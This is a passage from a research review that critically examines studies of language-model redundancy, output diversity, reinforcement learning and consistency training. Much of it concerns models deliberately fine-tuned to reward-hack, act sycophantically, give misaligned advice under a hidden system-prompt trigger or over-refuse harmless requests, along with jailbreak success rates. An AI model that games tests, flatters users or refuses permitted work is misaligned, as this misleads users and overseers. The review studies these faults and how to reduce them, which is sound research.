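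The largest model still had useful backups. In a separate test with more damage, freezing them raised its loss from 0.58 to 0.88 logits. The pattern also appeared when the researchers stored the copying heads' weights at low precision instead of removing the heads. In the smallest model, 55% of the damage reached the output, compared with 91% in the largest.

A loss of 0.38 leaves the right name well ahead on average, because the normal margin is about 4.3 logits. The study also covers only one task. Still, it suggests that pruning that does little harm to a small model may do more harm to a large one.

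### Damaged prompts instead of damaged models

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) comes closer to the question of rewording by testing models on damaged prompts. Garg and Beck trained small transformers to continue number sequences, using only clean examples, then tested them on sequences with some numbers deleted or replaced. They also tested five pretrained models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on prompts with words deleted, replaced or misspelled, or with irrelevant sentences inserted. The models often still answered correctly, but accuracy fell as the damage increased.

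In one small model, the researchers also switched off four, six or all eight attention heads in a single layer. Accuracy on damaged sequences, averaged over the choice of layer, stayed close to its previous level. The model therefore seems to have some redundancy, with no single layer's heads essential for the recovery, though the average could hide one layer that matters a lot. The test also doesn't compare models with more and fewer routes, so it cannot show that redundancy is why the model can handle damaged inputs.

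Fine-tuning on damaged sequences had a much larger effect. The model's accuracy originally fell to 50% when 40% of the numbers were damaged. After fine-tuning, it fell that far only when 90% were damaged, with no measurable loss on clean sequences. The model's response to damage also became closer to linear, so the effects of small changes in its internal state better predicted those of larger ones. Garg and Beck do not report whether the number of working routes changed, so the gain could have come from better use of the existing ones.

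### Do distilled models break more easily?

Researchers can compare a model with a smaller one distilled from it. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT2, which has half as many layers, on continuing a sequence such as 1, 2, 3, 4. They matched attention heads that do the same job in the two models and disabled them. The table shows how much of each model's preference for the right number disappeared.

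| Job of the disabled head | Lost by GPT-2 | Lost by DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the numbers | 33% | 88% |
| Moving them to the end of the prompt | 42% | 73% |
| Working out the next number | 35% | 78% |

Disabling a single component did more damage in student models than in their teachers. On average, it did about four times as much damage in DistilGPT2 as in GPT-2, about 2.7 times as much in the student of a BERT pair, and about 2.6 times as much in a 4-billion-parameter student as in its 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher.

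Part of the fourfold difference in damage comes from size. DistilGPT2 has 72 heads and GPT-2 has 144, so if each model spread the same work evenly over its heads, losing one would do twice as much damage in DistilGPT2. The fourfold difference suggests that DistilGPT2 also spreads its work less evenly. Haskins and Adams did not compare it with a model of the same size trained without a teacher, so distillation may not be the cause.

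The student's changes were not all losses. One of its MLP layers seemed to do the work of two in GPT-2. The student also had no counterpart to a GPT-2 layer that favoured repeating the last number. Disabling that layer in GPT-2 slightly improved its preference for the right answer, which fits the example of the noisy route, where removing the right component helps.

Haskins and Adams cite earlier evidence that distilled models perform less well on unfamiliar or corrupted inputs, but their own experiments only disable components. A distilled model could depend heavily on one attention head and still give the same answer however a question is worded, if that head responds to every wording in the same way.

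### Adding routes on purpose

If averaging reduces errors, adding varied routes should make a model more reliable. Chakrabarti and Balachundhar (2025), in *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models*, make this argument about hallucinations, which are answers containing invented or unsupported claims. They take the averaging formula from portfolio theory, where an investor reduces risk by holding assets that don't all fall together. If v is the variance of the combined error and δ is the size of error that counts as a hallucination, their bound is

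P(hallucination) ≤ v / (v + δ²)

With δ = s, the bound is 0.5 for a single route and about 0.29 (0.4/1.4) for the four routes in the earlier example. The bound is only an upper limit, so lowering it does not guarantee fewer hallucinations.

ND-LoRA runs several parallel versions of a model's computation, called streams, and combines their outputs. The streams share most of their weights, but each has its own small LoRA matrices and learned prefix. A penalty discourages the streams from becoming too similar. The experiments used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model.

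The paper reports that this reduced hallucinations by up to 25.6%, and by 14.6% on average over six tests, but these figures are relative increases in test scores. In the best case, the score rose from 0.400 to 0.502, so wrong answers fell from 60% to about 50%, a reduction of 17%. That test, part of the HaluEval benchmark, asks the model to judge whether a summary contains invented content. If half of the summaries contain some, random guessing would also score about 0.5.

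The average of 14.6% uses whichever number of streams scored best on each test, so it overstates the method's benefit. With four streams on every test, the average was 12.8%. On four tests of factual knowledge, extra streams brought no gain on three and a gain of 0.8% on the fourth.

More streams did not always help. Chakrabarti and Balachundhar explain this by assuming that the streams become more alike as their number grows. In the averaging formula, the variance increases from 0.4s² to 0.475s² when the number of routes goes from four to eight and r rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

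The evidence that diversity caused the gains is weaker than the paper suggests. On the HaluEval summary test, differences in diversity accounted for only 24% of the variance in scores. The version with the most diverse streams improved scores by 4.9% on average, while the full method, whose streams were less diverse, improved them by 12.8%. The full method also concentrated its changes on the attention layers, which may explain more of the gain.

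To test causation, the researchers replaced some of one stream's internal states with another's, which made the streams more alike. Scores fell by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points. The paper reports p-values below 0.001, but its standard errors of 0.9 to 1.0 points are larger than the drops. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the standard errors are for the separate scores rather than the paired differences. Swapping internal states also puts the wrong information into a stream, so even a real drop might not come from the loss of diversity.

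The experiment suggests that parallel streams can help a small model on some tests. But the researchers added and trained these streams for the purpose, and the errors of a model's existing redundant routes may not be as varied. The researchers also did not measure whether answers to reworded questions became more consistent.

### An experiment that could separate the two accounts

The causal evidence on existing redundancy comes from experiments that delete or freeze components, which test how a model responds to internal damage. The evidence linking redundancy to how steady a model is when the prompt changes is correlational. To test that link, researchers would have to change the number of pathways and measure how much answers vary across equivalent prompts.

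Researchers could start with OLMo-7B and the sparse version that Draye and colleagues made from it, because both learned from the same dataset. They could give both versions the same questions in many wordings and sample each wording repeatedly to separate wording variance from sampling variance. They would need several levels of sparsity and several training runs at each level. They would also need to compare models of similar accuracy, because a model that is nearly always right or nearly always wrong has little variance to reduce. They should count the working routes by deleting components in combination, since a search for the smallest circuit leaves out spare routes.

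Removing pathways should make answers more consistent if redundancy causes variance, and less consistent if the pathways average out one another's errors. But sparse training also moves work to different heads, so a change in consistency might come from that reorganisation rather than from the number of pathways.

A test inside a single unchanged model would avoid this problem. Researchers could give the model two wordings of a question and, at the position where the answer begins, fix the output of each suspected backup head at its average over both wordings. If the answers moved closer together, those heads had been passing on the difference in wording, and if the answers moved further apart, the heads had been cancelling it. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads would show how much of the change came from fixing heads in general.

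## What is lost when a model's outputs become less varied?

Variety among a model's responses is useful when someone wants several different ideas, or when a problem is so hard that only one attempt in many succeeds. Training that narrows a model's outputs can therefore remove useful variety along with errors.

Most of the evidence concerns post-training in general, the work developers do to turn a base model (one trained only to continue text) into an assistant. Post-training makes responses much more alike. Some of the lost variety is mistakes and irrelevant text, but on many tasks the correct responses also become more alike. After reinforcement learning, a model may also fail on hard problems that the base model could sometimes solve. Only two of the studies below train for consistency itself. In one of them, rewarding agreement made the model settle on its most common answer, whether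 or not that answer was correct.

### Fewer ways to continue

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure the narrowing with the branching factor, an estimate of how many plausible next tokens a model has at each step. For responses of N tokens to a prompt x, it is

B = exp( H(Y | x) / N )

H is the entropy of the whole response, so H / N is the average entropy per token. A model that always sampled from four equally likely tokens would have a branching factor of 4. If it always sampled from two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy per token would be 0.325 and the branching factor 1.38.

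Yang and colleagues compared base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 with aligned versions, which are trained to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences. They took 50 samples per prompt on tasks ranging from multiple-choice questions to story writing. Alignment cut the branching factor, the number of plausible choices per token, to between a half and a fifth of its original value overall. The drop was largest at the start of a response, where the branching factor sometimes fell from 12 to 1.2. A drop of that size over the first five tokens reduces the number of plausible ways to write them from about 250,000 to two or three.

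Because their outputs vary less, aligned models are less sensitive to sampling settings. When Yang and colleagues switched from their default settings to the most random ones, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model's accuracy on science and mathematics questions fell from 78.0% to 63.5%. The aligned version's accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%.

They also tested whether alignment creates these narrow paths or only steers the model onto them. The 70-billion-parameter base model wrote the responses, but a much smaller aligned model supplied one word whenever the base model gave no next word a high probability. Most of the supplied words came early in the response, and the branching factor then dropped quickly. The researchers conclude that the narrow paths already exist in the base model, and that alignment mainly teaches it stock openings, such as "Sure", that lead into them.

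The nudges replaced the steps where the base model was least certain, which may explain some of the drop. But the base model's weights never changed, so a model's outputs can evidently become much narrower without the loss of any internal pathway.

### How much useful information disappears?

The branching factor counts tokens, so it can't distinguish ten ideas from one idea worded in ten ways. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, looked at variety in concepts instead. They compared five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. Only one model in each pair had been trained on human or AI preferences. To simulate a population, they gave the model a different persona or other context for each simulated person, or raised the temperature.

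In one task, each simulated person twice named the colour they associate with a word, such as "chalk". Real people tend to repeat themselves but differ from one another, so the researchers measured the gap between the variation within a person and the variation between people. Humans scored 15.82, and every model scored lower. Preference training lowered the models' scores by 0.495 on average. If that figure is in the same units, it is about 3% of the human score, so preference training probably explains little of the difference between models and people.

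The other task used questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Murthy and colleagues used the answers to estimate the probability that a population holds more than one concept of the same thing. Among humans, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for US politicians. Preference training lowered the probability for models by 0.079 on average. Murthy and colleagues write in the abstract that no model reached human-like diversity, but in the results section they mention a few models without preference training that did so on this task.

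Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that alignment removes little of value. They sampled five responses per question from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and its chat version, using 434 questions on disputed topics and 50 open-ended ones. On the disputed topics, the overlap in vocabulary between two responses to the same question rose from 0.17 to 0.36 after alignment. But the average response grew from 37 words to 412, and its helpfulness, as rated by GPT-4, rose from 2.21 to 4.78 out of 5.

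Lake and colleagues then searched the base model's responses to the open-ended questions for information the chat model had left out. Responses with such information were usually unhelpful. On the disputed topics, the base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model much more often presented both sides.

Suppose a base model is asked five times whether homework helps children learn, and it answers yes three times and no twice. An aligned model might give the same two-sided answer all five times. The responses no longer vary, but every user now sees both views. Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism, where different samples express different views, to Overton pluralism, where one response covers the range of reasonable views.

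The two studies are compatible because they concern different uses. Someone who wants to understand a dispute is better off with both sides in one response. But a researcher simulating a survey needs respondents who disagree, and a writer who wants ten stories needs ten different responses. Lake and colleagues' questions mostly ask for information or advice, so their conclusion may not extend to creative work.

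Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, separated the variety lost because a model makes fewer errors from the variety lost among its correct answers. They generated 16 responses per prompt with each of 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released copies from each stage of training. On six tasks with checkable answers, they measured how much the responses differed in meaning, first among all 16 and then among the correct ones.

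| Task | Share of the lost variety that was also lost among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following explicit instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | under 10% |

Lake and colleagues' reading therefore fits HumanEval well, since nearly all the lost variety there came from wrong answers. It fits IFEval badly.

In creative writing, post-training can improve individual stories while making them more alike. Karouzos and colleagues estimate that 16 samples from the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories, compared with about 2.6 after full post-training. A judge model preferred the post-trained stories more than 97% of the time.

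The training data seems to affect when variety is lost. A version fine-tuned on reasoning from only two teacher models kept 38% of the base model's variety after fine-tuning, while a version fine-tuned on more varied sources kept 62%. The second version started from the first, so the comparison is not independent. After all the training stages, the two had kept similar amounts, 38% and 34% respectively. Versions that skipped fine-tuning and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% on average, but they solved only 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% and 80% for the two fine-tuned versions.

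### Repetitive refusals

Refusals are an extreme case of narrow training data and may have caused some of the over-refusal after BCT. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied the same problem in ordinary safety training, where developers pair harmful requests with standard refusals.

The refusals in the WildJailbreak training data were repetitive, with only 4.8% of two-token sequences distinct, compared with 20.5% in general instruction data. The paper's introduction presents the 4.8% as an average over three safety datasets, but the results table gives it for WildJailbreak alone and lists the other two at 10.3% and 15.2%.

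They then fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on mixtures with increasing shares of safety data. False refusals on the harmless requests in XSTest rose from 63% with no safety data to 84% with 40% safety data and 97% with only safety data. The starting figure is strange, because a model fine-tuned without safety data should have little reason to refuse so many harmless requests. The table's caption describes the measure as a "precision", so it may not be a simple refusal rate.

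The experiment also can't show that repetition caused the refusals, because a mixture with more safety data contains more examples of refusals as well as more repetition. A better test would keep the number of these examples fixed and vary only their wording.

Liu and colleagues attribute the false refusals to a change inside the model, in which the variation in the residual stream becomes concentrated along a few directions. They added a loss term that they describe as a penalty on this concentration. The model's score for handling harmless XSTest requests rose from 0.51 to 0.86, its safety scores improved, and its MMLU accuracy stayed at 42%. But the formula they give is

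L = − (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_d²)

where σ₁² is the variation along the strongest direction, σ₂² along the next, and so on through all d directions. Lowering L puts a larger share of the variation into the top k directions, which is the opposite of a penalty on concentration. If they ran the formula as printed, the remedy worked by increasing what they blame for the problem.

### What repeated attempts can recover

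Variety matters in a more measurable way when a model can try a problem many times and someone can check the results, for instance by running a program against tests. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Researchers average this over all the problems in a test. Suppose a test has two problems, which a model solves with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. After training, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.

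| Attempts (k) | Average pass@k before | Average pass@k after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

The trained model does better with one or two attempts and worse with three or more, because it never solves the second problem. Its average sampling variance, p(1 − p), has fallen from 0.17 to 0.045. A study that measured only steadiness and single-attempt accuracy would show improvement in both.

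### Does reinforcement learning narrow what a model can solve?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and training reinforces the correct ones. On mathematics, programming and visual problems, the trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

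The base model's advantage at large k doesn't seem to come from lucky guesses. When the researchers read its correct answers to 25 very hard school mathematics problems, they found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the problems. The trained model's lower randomness explains only part of the gap. Raising its temperature until its entropy matched the base model's helped slightly, but the base model still did better at large k.

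A model distilled from a stronger model's reasoning beat its own base model by a clear margin across the range of k. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can teach a model new ways of solving problems, while current reinforcement learning mostly makes it more likely to use the ones it already has.

In the worked example, the second problem's success rate fell to zero. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) suggests how this could happen. It reports that as a model comes to give fewer different answers to questions it has solved, its answers to unsolved questions become less varied too. *DyJR* (2026) describes a controlled test in which researchers first taught a model five types of solution to database questions. After GRPO, for 95% of the questions, only one type appeared in the model's 32 responses.

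Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, agree that pass@k often falls at large k, but dispute that this means the model has learned nothing new. In their experiments, the model made eight attempts at each training problem. If one succeeded, the success rate was probably around 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at almost 1. More training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions more alike. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the data, single-attempt accuracy on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

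They also found that the trained model could solve some problems the base model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the base model could solve. Some of these differences will be due to chance, since a model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. In a second, more convincing experiment, they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

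Chen and colleagues turned this into a method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, which trains the model mostly on problems it rarely or never solves. The percentages in the table are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Training | MATH-500, k = 1 | MATH-500, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 96.2 | 7.4 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 77.5 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 46.7 |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 75.6 | 96.6 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

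The new method kept most of GRPO's gain on single attempts without the loss at large k. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 53.3% to 63.3% is three problems, and the study covers one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that a different choice of training problems can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. So the loss at large k looks like a common result of standard training recipes, and one that developers can at least reduce.

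Making outputs more random does not reliably improve reasoning. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compared several training methods and found that some raised entropy substantially without a matching improvement in reasoning.

### Rewarding agreement directly

The studies discussed so far trained models to be helpful, safe or correct, and the loss of variety was a side effect. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, study test-time reinforcement learning, which rewards consistency itself. The method samples several answers to an unlabelled problem and rewards those that match the majority. It resembles Flip-Flop Consistency, except that the votes come from repeated samples of one prompt instead of different wordings.

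In a simplified version, the reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it. Training favours answers whose reward is above average, so the push on answer i is

pᵢ − Σ pⱼ²

If three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each is rewarded by its probability, the average reward is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. The answers' rewards differ from that average by +0.12, −0.08 and −0.18, so training makes the leading answer more likely and the others less likely, whichever one is correct. Hwang and Hwang prove that in this simplified setting, unless something keeps the answers spread out, the answer that was most common at the start almost always wins. If the correct answer started at 0.3, it can disappear from the samples, and then even a perfect checker could not find it.

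One remedy is to give the model a bonus for rare answers during training. In a study on MATH-500 with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the bonus prevented the collapse in variety, kept more correct answers among the samples and raised pass@32, but it lowered pass@1 compared with training without it. By the study's calculations, the bonus has to be two to three times as large if the researcher adds it after GRPO has rescaled the rewards.

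Hwang and Hwang also prove that if a method for spreading out a model's answers treats them all alike, it never changes their order. Such a method can keep a correct answer available but can't move it ahead of a wrong majority answer.

*Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) trains models to agree across languages. After training, the models needed fewer samples to come close to their best majority-vote accuracy. This saves computation, but one would also expect it if the samples had become more alike, because extra votes would then add less.

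It is still unknown how much variety models lose when trained with BCT, ACT, OPCT or RMCT. The experiments described earlier tested accuracy, refusals and instruction-following, but not pass@k or the range of ideas and stories. BCT with one saved response per prompt may reduce variety the most, since OPCT and RMCT do not train the model towards a single fixed response. Researchers could measure the loss by sampling each trained model many times on clean prompts, then comparing its pass@k and number of distinct ideas with the original model's.

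## Does the consistency generalise, and can it fix the wrong behaviour in place?

Consistency training makes a model's usual behaviour more regular, which is a problem if the usual behaviour is bad. Africa and Mani tested this risk on models they had trained to misbehave. Consistency training usually reduced some faults, such as cheating on tasks, but on average it increased sycophancy. With most methods, the increase seems to come largely from one model that had never been instruction-tuned. Training against one fault can also change others, for better or worse. It is still unknown whether a model that is consistent in tests is also consistent in ordinary use.

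### When the usual answer is wrong

Majority voting shows how training for agreement could make a fault more common. Suppose a model shows a fault in a share p of its responses to a prompt. A researcher samples five responses and trains the model on whatever the majority does. The fault wins if at least three of the five responses show it:

P(fault wins) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If training reproduces the result of the vote exactly, the researcher can then repeat the process on the trained model.

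| Responses with the fault | After one vote | After two votes |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 84% | 97% |

A model's overall fault rate isn't enough to predict whether voting will reduce the fault. Suppose two models both show a fault in 40% of responses. The first shows it 40% of the time on every prompt, and a majority vote over five responses lowers its rate to 32%. The second shows it 80% of the time on half the prompts and never on the rest, and the same vote raises its rate to 47%.

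### Models with deliberate faults

Africa and Mani started with seven open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and fine-tuned copies of each to show one of four faults:

- **Reward hacking** means getting a high score without doing the task, for instance by writing code that only returns the answers the tests expect.
- **Emergent misalignment** is broad harmful behaviour that follows from narrow training, here on risky financial advice.
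- **Sycophancy** came from about 20 examples in which the model confirmed a user's correct answer to a greatest-common-divisor problem. In the test, the user gave a wrong answer, such as 8 for the numbers 48 and 18.
- **Spurious correlation** meant rating a restaurant review as positive because it mentioned the ambiance.

They repeated the fine-tuning with different random seeds for all but the largest models, producing 108 faulty models. Researchers call these "model organisms", after the animals that biologists study in place of humans.

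They then ran seven consistency methods on these models, 602 runs in all. Two were ACT and BCT. In the other five, the model writes its own answers to new prompts and then trains on them:

- Self-confidence samples three answers and keeps the one that the model itself finds most likely per token.
- Diverse decoding generates answers in three different ways, and a separate ranking model picks one.
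- Multi-view consistency keeps a plain answer only if it agrees with a step-by-step version or a structured one.
- Self-refinement asks the model to improve its own draft.
- Self-rewarding asks the model to grade its answer from 0 to 5, and adds the grade to the training text.

### Which faults fell and which rose

The table gives the average fault rate before consistency training, in per cent, and the average change in percentage points. The ACT and BCT results exclude the 70-billion-parameter models.

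| Fault | Rate before | Five self-labelling methods | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1 | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0 | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3 | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6 | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Reward hacking fell in all 20 ACT runs and in 19 of the 20 BCT runs. Sycophancy fell in 2 of the 20 ACT runs and in 7 of the 20 BCT runs. The BCT result for sycophancy could be due to chance, so the evidence that BCT increases sycophancy is weaker than the average suggests.

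Sycophancy fell in 25% of runs across all seven methods. Africa and Mani treat the other 75% as increases, but their measure records only whether the rate fell, so an unchanged run would also count as an increase.

The results for reward hacking reversed in the two 70-billion-parameter models. The self-labelling methods raised reward hacking by an average of 23 points and lowered it in none of the ten runs, although emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking is more organised in larger models and therefore harder to disrupt. They ran each combination only once and call these results exploratory.

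### Did the models lose their general ability?

The large effects of ACT and BCT may partly reflect damage to the models. The next table gives average scores (%) on general tests after training. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Guessing would score about 25% on MMLU and GPQA.

| Method | MMLU | GPQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | 52.9 | 27.0 | 39.0 |
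| Diverse decoding | 52.6 | 20.7 | 35.9 |
| Multi-view consistency | 52.2 | 29.0 | 34.8 |
| Self-refinement | 52.3 | 27.7 | 38.5 |
| Self-rewarding | 52.3 | 22.2 | 34.7 |
| ACT | 28.2 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| BCT | 25.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

After ACT and BCT, the models scored close to the guessing rate on MMLU and far below it on GPQA, so they must often have failed to give a usable answer. Such a model might stop cheating on coding tasks because it can no longer write code. Africa and Mani describe the two methods as trading capability for safety. But in the sycophancy experiments by Irpan and colleagues, the same methods lowered MMLU accuracy by at most about 2.5 points, so such damage isn't inevitable.

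The appendix gives no scores from before consistency training, so it is hard to say how much ability the training removed. Its tables are also inconsistent. In the breakdown by method, the 482 self-labelling runs on the smaller models average about 52% on MMLU, with little spread, but in the breakdown by model, what seem to be the same runs average between 25% and 42%, depending on the model.

The way Africa and Mani implemented the two methods may have contributed. At each step, they run the model on the clean prompt to get the target, and they don't mention using a frozen copy. If the target moves with the model, the empty solution becomes possible again. ACT may also have had very little to match. It compares activations over the ending that both prompts share, but in the published sycophancy example the clean prompt ends with the numbers in the problem and the cued one ends with "Is this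 right?".

Damage could also distort the sycophancy results. The judge model could only classify a reply as agreeing with the user's wrong answer or correcting it, so there was no suitable category for a garbled reply.

Most runs also made the models more willing to help with harmful requests. On StrongREJECT, which scores such help from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. A higher score means more harmful help, although one passage in the appendix describes the increase as an improvement in safety.

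### Does choosing the best sample explain the changes?

Some self-labelling methods generate k answers and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove when this makes a fault more common. Let M be 1 if an answer shows the fault and 0 otherwise, let S be its score, and define

η(s) = P(M = 1 | S = s)

η is the share of answers with score s that show the fault. Keeping the highest-scoring of k answers makes the fault more common if η rises with the score and less common if η falls. A larger k strengthens either effect.

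The proof compares the highest of k independent scores with a single score. The highest is below a threshold t only if all k are, so

P(highest score ≤ t) = P(S ≤ t)ᵏ ≤ P(S ≤ t)

Choosing the top answer therefore shifts the training data towards high scores. Suppose, for example, that half of all answers score high and half score low, and the fault appears in 60% of high-scoring answers and 20% of low-scoring ones. A single answer shows the fault 40% of the time. The best of three is a high-scoring answer with probability 7/8, so it shows the fault 55% of the time.

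In most of Africa and Mani's data, however, η was almost flat, varying by less than 10 points between low-scoring and high-scoring answers. Choosing the top answer should then change little. In a test on reward hacking in Llama 3.1 8B, three methods reduced the fault by 15% to 22% with only one answer per prompt, and by 7% to 10% with 16. (These are probably relative reductions, because a related experiment reports a fall of 39% from a starting rate of 22.8%.)

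They conclude that the main cause is a shift in the training distribution. The answers each method collects differ, as a group, from what the model would normally write, and training moves the model towards them. In the related experiment, they replaced half of the collected answers with another model's. Answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama strengthened the reduction from 19.5% to 39.0%, while answers from a stronger 70-billion-parameter Llama weakened it from 24.9% to 2.4%. The 19.5% and 24.9% both come from runs with no answers replaced, so differences of about five points may be noise.

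This explanation is plausible, but it rests mainly on ruling out the alternative. Africa and Mani define the shift as a KL divergence, but they don't show that methods with a larger shift have larger effects. Training on a model's own text doesn't produce a shift by itself, either. If y is an unfiltered sample from the model, the average push on the weights is zero:

E[ ∇ log p_θ(y | x) ] = 0

With one answer per prompt, the effect must come from something else, such as a lower sampling temperature, the length limit, the grade that self-rewarding adds, or chance in a small sample.

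### The self-training control

To separate the effect of selecting answers from the effect of training on self-written ones, Africa and Mani trained four of the models on a single temperature-0 answer per prompt, with no scoring or filtering. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points on average. Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points, whereas four of the five self-labelling methods raised it by 4.2 to 7.8 points. They conclude that training on self-written answers suppresses reward hacking and that selection increases sycophancy.

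The second conclusion is less secure. When they compared matching runs, only multi-view consistency raised sycophancy significantly more than the control did. The curves of η were also nearly flat for sycophancy, which by their own argument counts against selection as the cause. Self-refinement, which raised sycophancy the most of the five, doesn't choose between samples.

They also suggest that the type of fault matters. Sycophancy, or agreeing with the user, is a simple strategy that works on almost any prompt, while reward hacking takes many forms and may be easier to disrupt. As evidence, they report that the training answers written by a small and a large Llama model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This compares two models, so it is only indirect evidence of how stable the behaviour is within one model.

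Majority voting alone doesn't explain the difference between the two faults. Both started at similar overall rates, 76% and 78%, so we would expect a vote to make both more common unless the faults were spread very differently across prompts.

### Why other studies found less sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues reduced sycophancy in all five of their models with BCT. Africa and Mani attribute the difference from their own results to the models' starting behaviour. Ordinary assistants mostly answer well on clean prompts, so consistency training teaches them to give those good answers on cued prompts too. Africa and Mani's faulty models were already sycophantic, so the answers used to train them were often sycophantic as well.

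This fits the self-labelling methods, but it fits BCT less well. BCT moves a model's probability of giving the user's wrong answer on the cued prompt towards its probability of giving that answer on the clean prompt, so it increases sycophancy only if the clean-prompt probability is higher. In the published example, the clean prompt is just the arithmetic problem, without the user's opinion. A model might still get it wrong, but nothing in the prompt favours the user's wrong answer. The increase in sycophancy after BCT may therefore come more from damage to the model or from the implementation than from wrong answers to clean prompts.

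Instruction tuning made a large difference to how the self-labelling methods affected sycophancy. They raised it by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. The average increase across all five smaller models was 4.2 points. If these figures come from the same runs, the base Llama model accounts for nearly all of that increase, because the other three models rose by less than half a point on average.

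Africa and Mani recommend correcting sycophancy before consistency training and repeating safety tests afterwards. They warn that developers may apply consistency training to a base model before the training that would protect it. This is sensible advice, but the results don't suggest that consistency training generally makes finished assistants more sycophantic.

### Spreading good behaviour to a hidden trigger

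BCT can also remove a fault that appears only under certain prompts, as long as the model behaves well without them. Gautam and colleagues tested this on inoculation prompting, in which developers fine-tune a model on data containing a harmful trait and add a system prompt describing that trait. The model then tends to show the trait only when given that prompt or a similar one.

After fine-tuning on dangerous advice about extreme sports, three models gave almost no misaligned answers without the system prompt. When the researchers restored it, the rate rose to between 29% and 40%. They then used at most 200 examples to train each model to give its own clean answers when the system prompt was present. This reduced the rate to nearly zero, while the same amount of ordinary instruction tuning reduced it only partly.

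For the model trained on extreme sports, the effect carried over to rewordings of the system prompt and to indirect versions, where at most 3% of answers were misaligned. Gautam and Shah report that the harshest test, a system prompt asking for a malicious and evil assistant, still produced misaligned answers about 11% to 17% of the time. The original models, without any of this training, gave misaligned answers to the same prompt 60% of the time on average, so the fine-tuning may not be the cause of much of the remaining misalignment.

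The researchers also compared training on all the clean answers with training only on those that passed a safety filter. Both worked, because nearly all the clean answers were already safe. If a model misbehaved without the system prompt, training on unfiltered answers could spread the misbehaviour.

### Training against one fault changes others

Gautam and colleagues also tested whether training Gemma 3 27B against one fault changed its other faults. The sycophancy column gives the biased reasoning rate relative to the untrained model. Distress is the average score out of 10 over 20 rejected answers to maths puzzles. The paper labels the ClearHarm column "attack success".

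| Training | Sycophancy | ClearHarm | Distress | Prefill attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| MLPCT against sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| BCT on disguised harmful requests | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| BCT for calm under rejection | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

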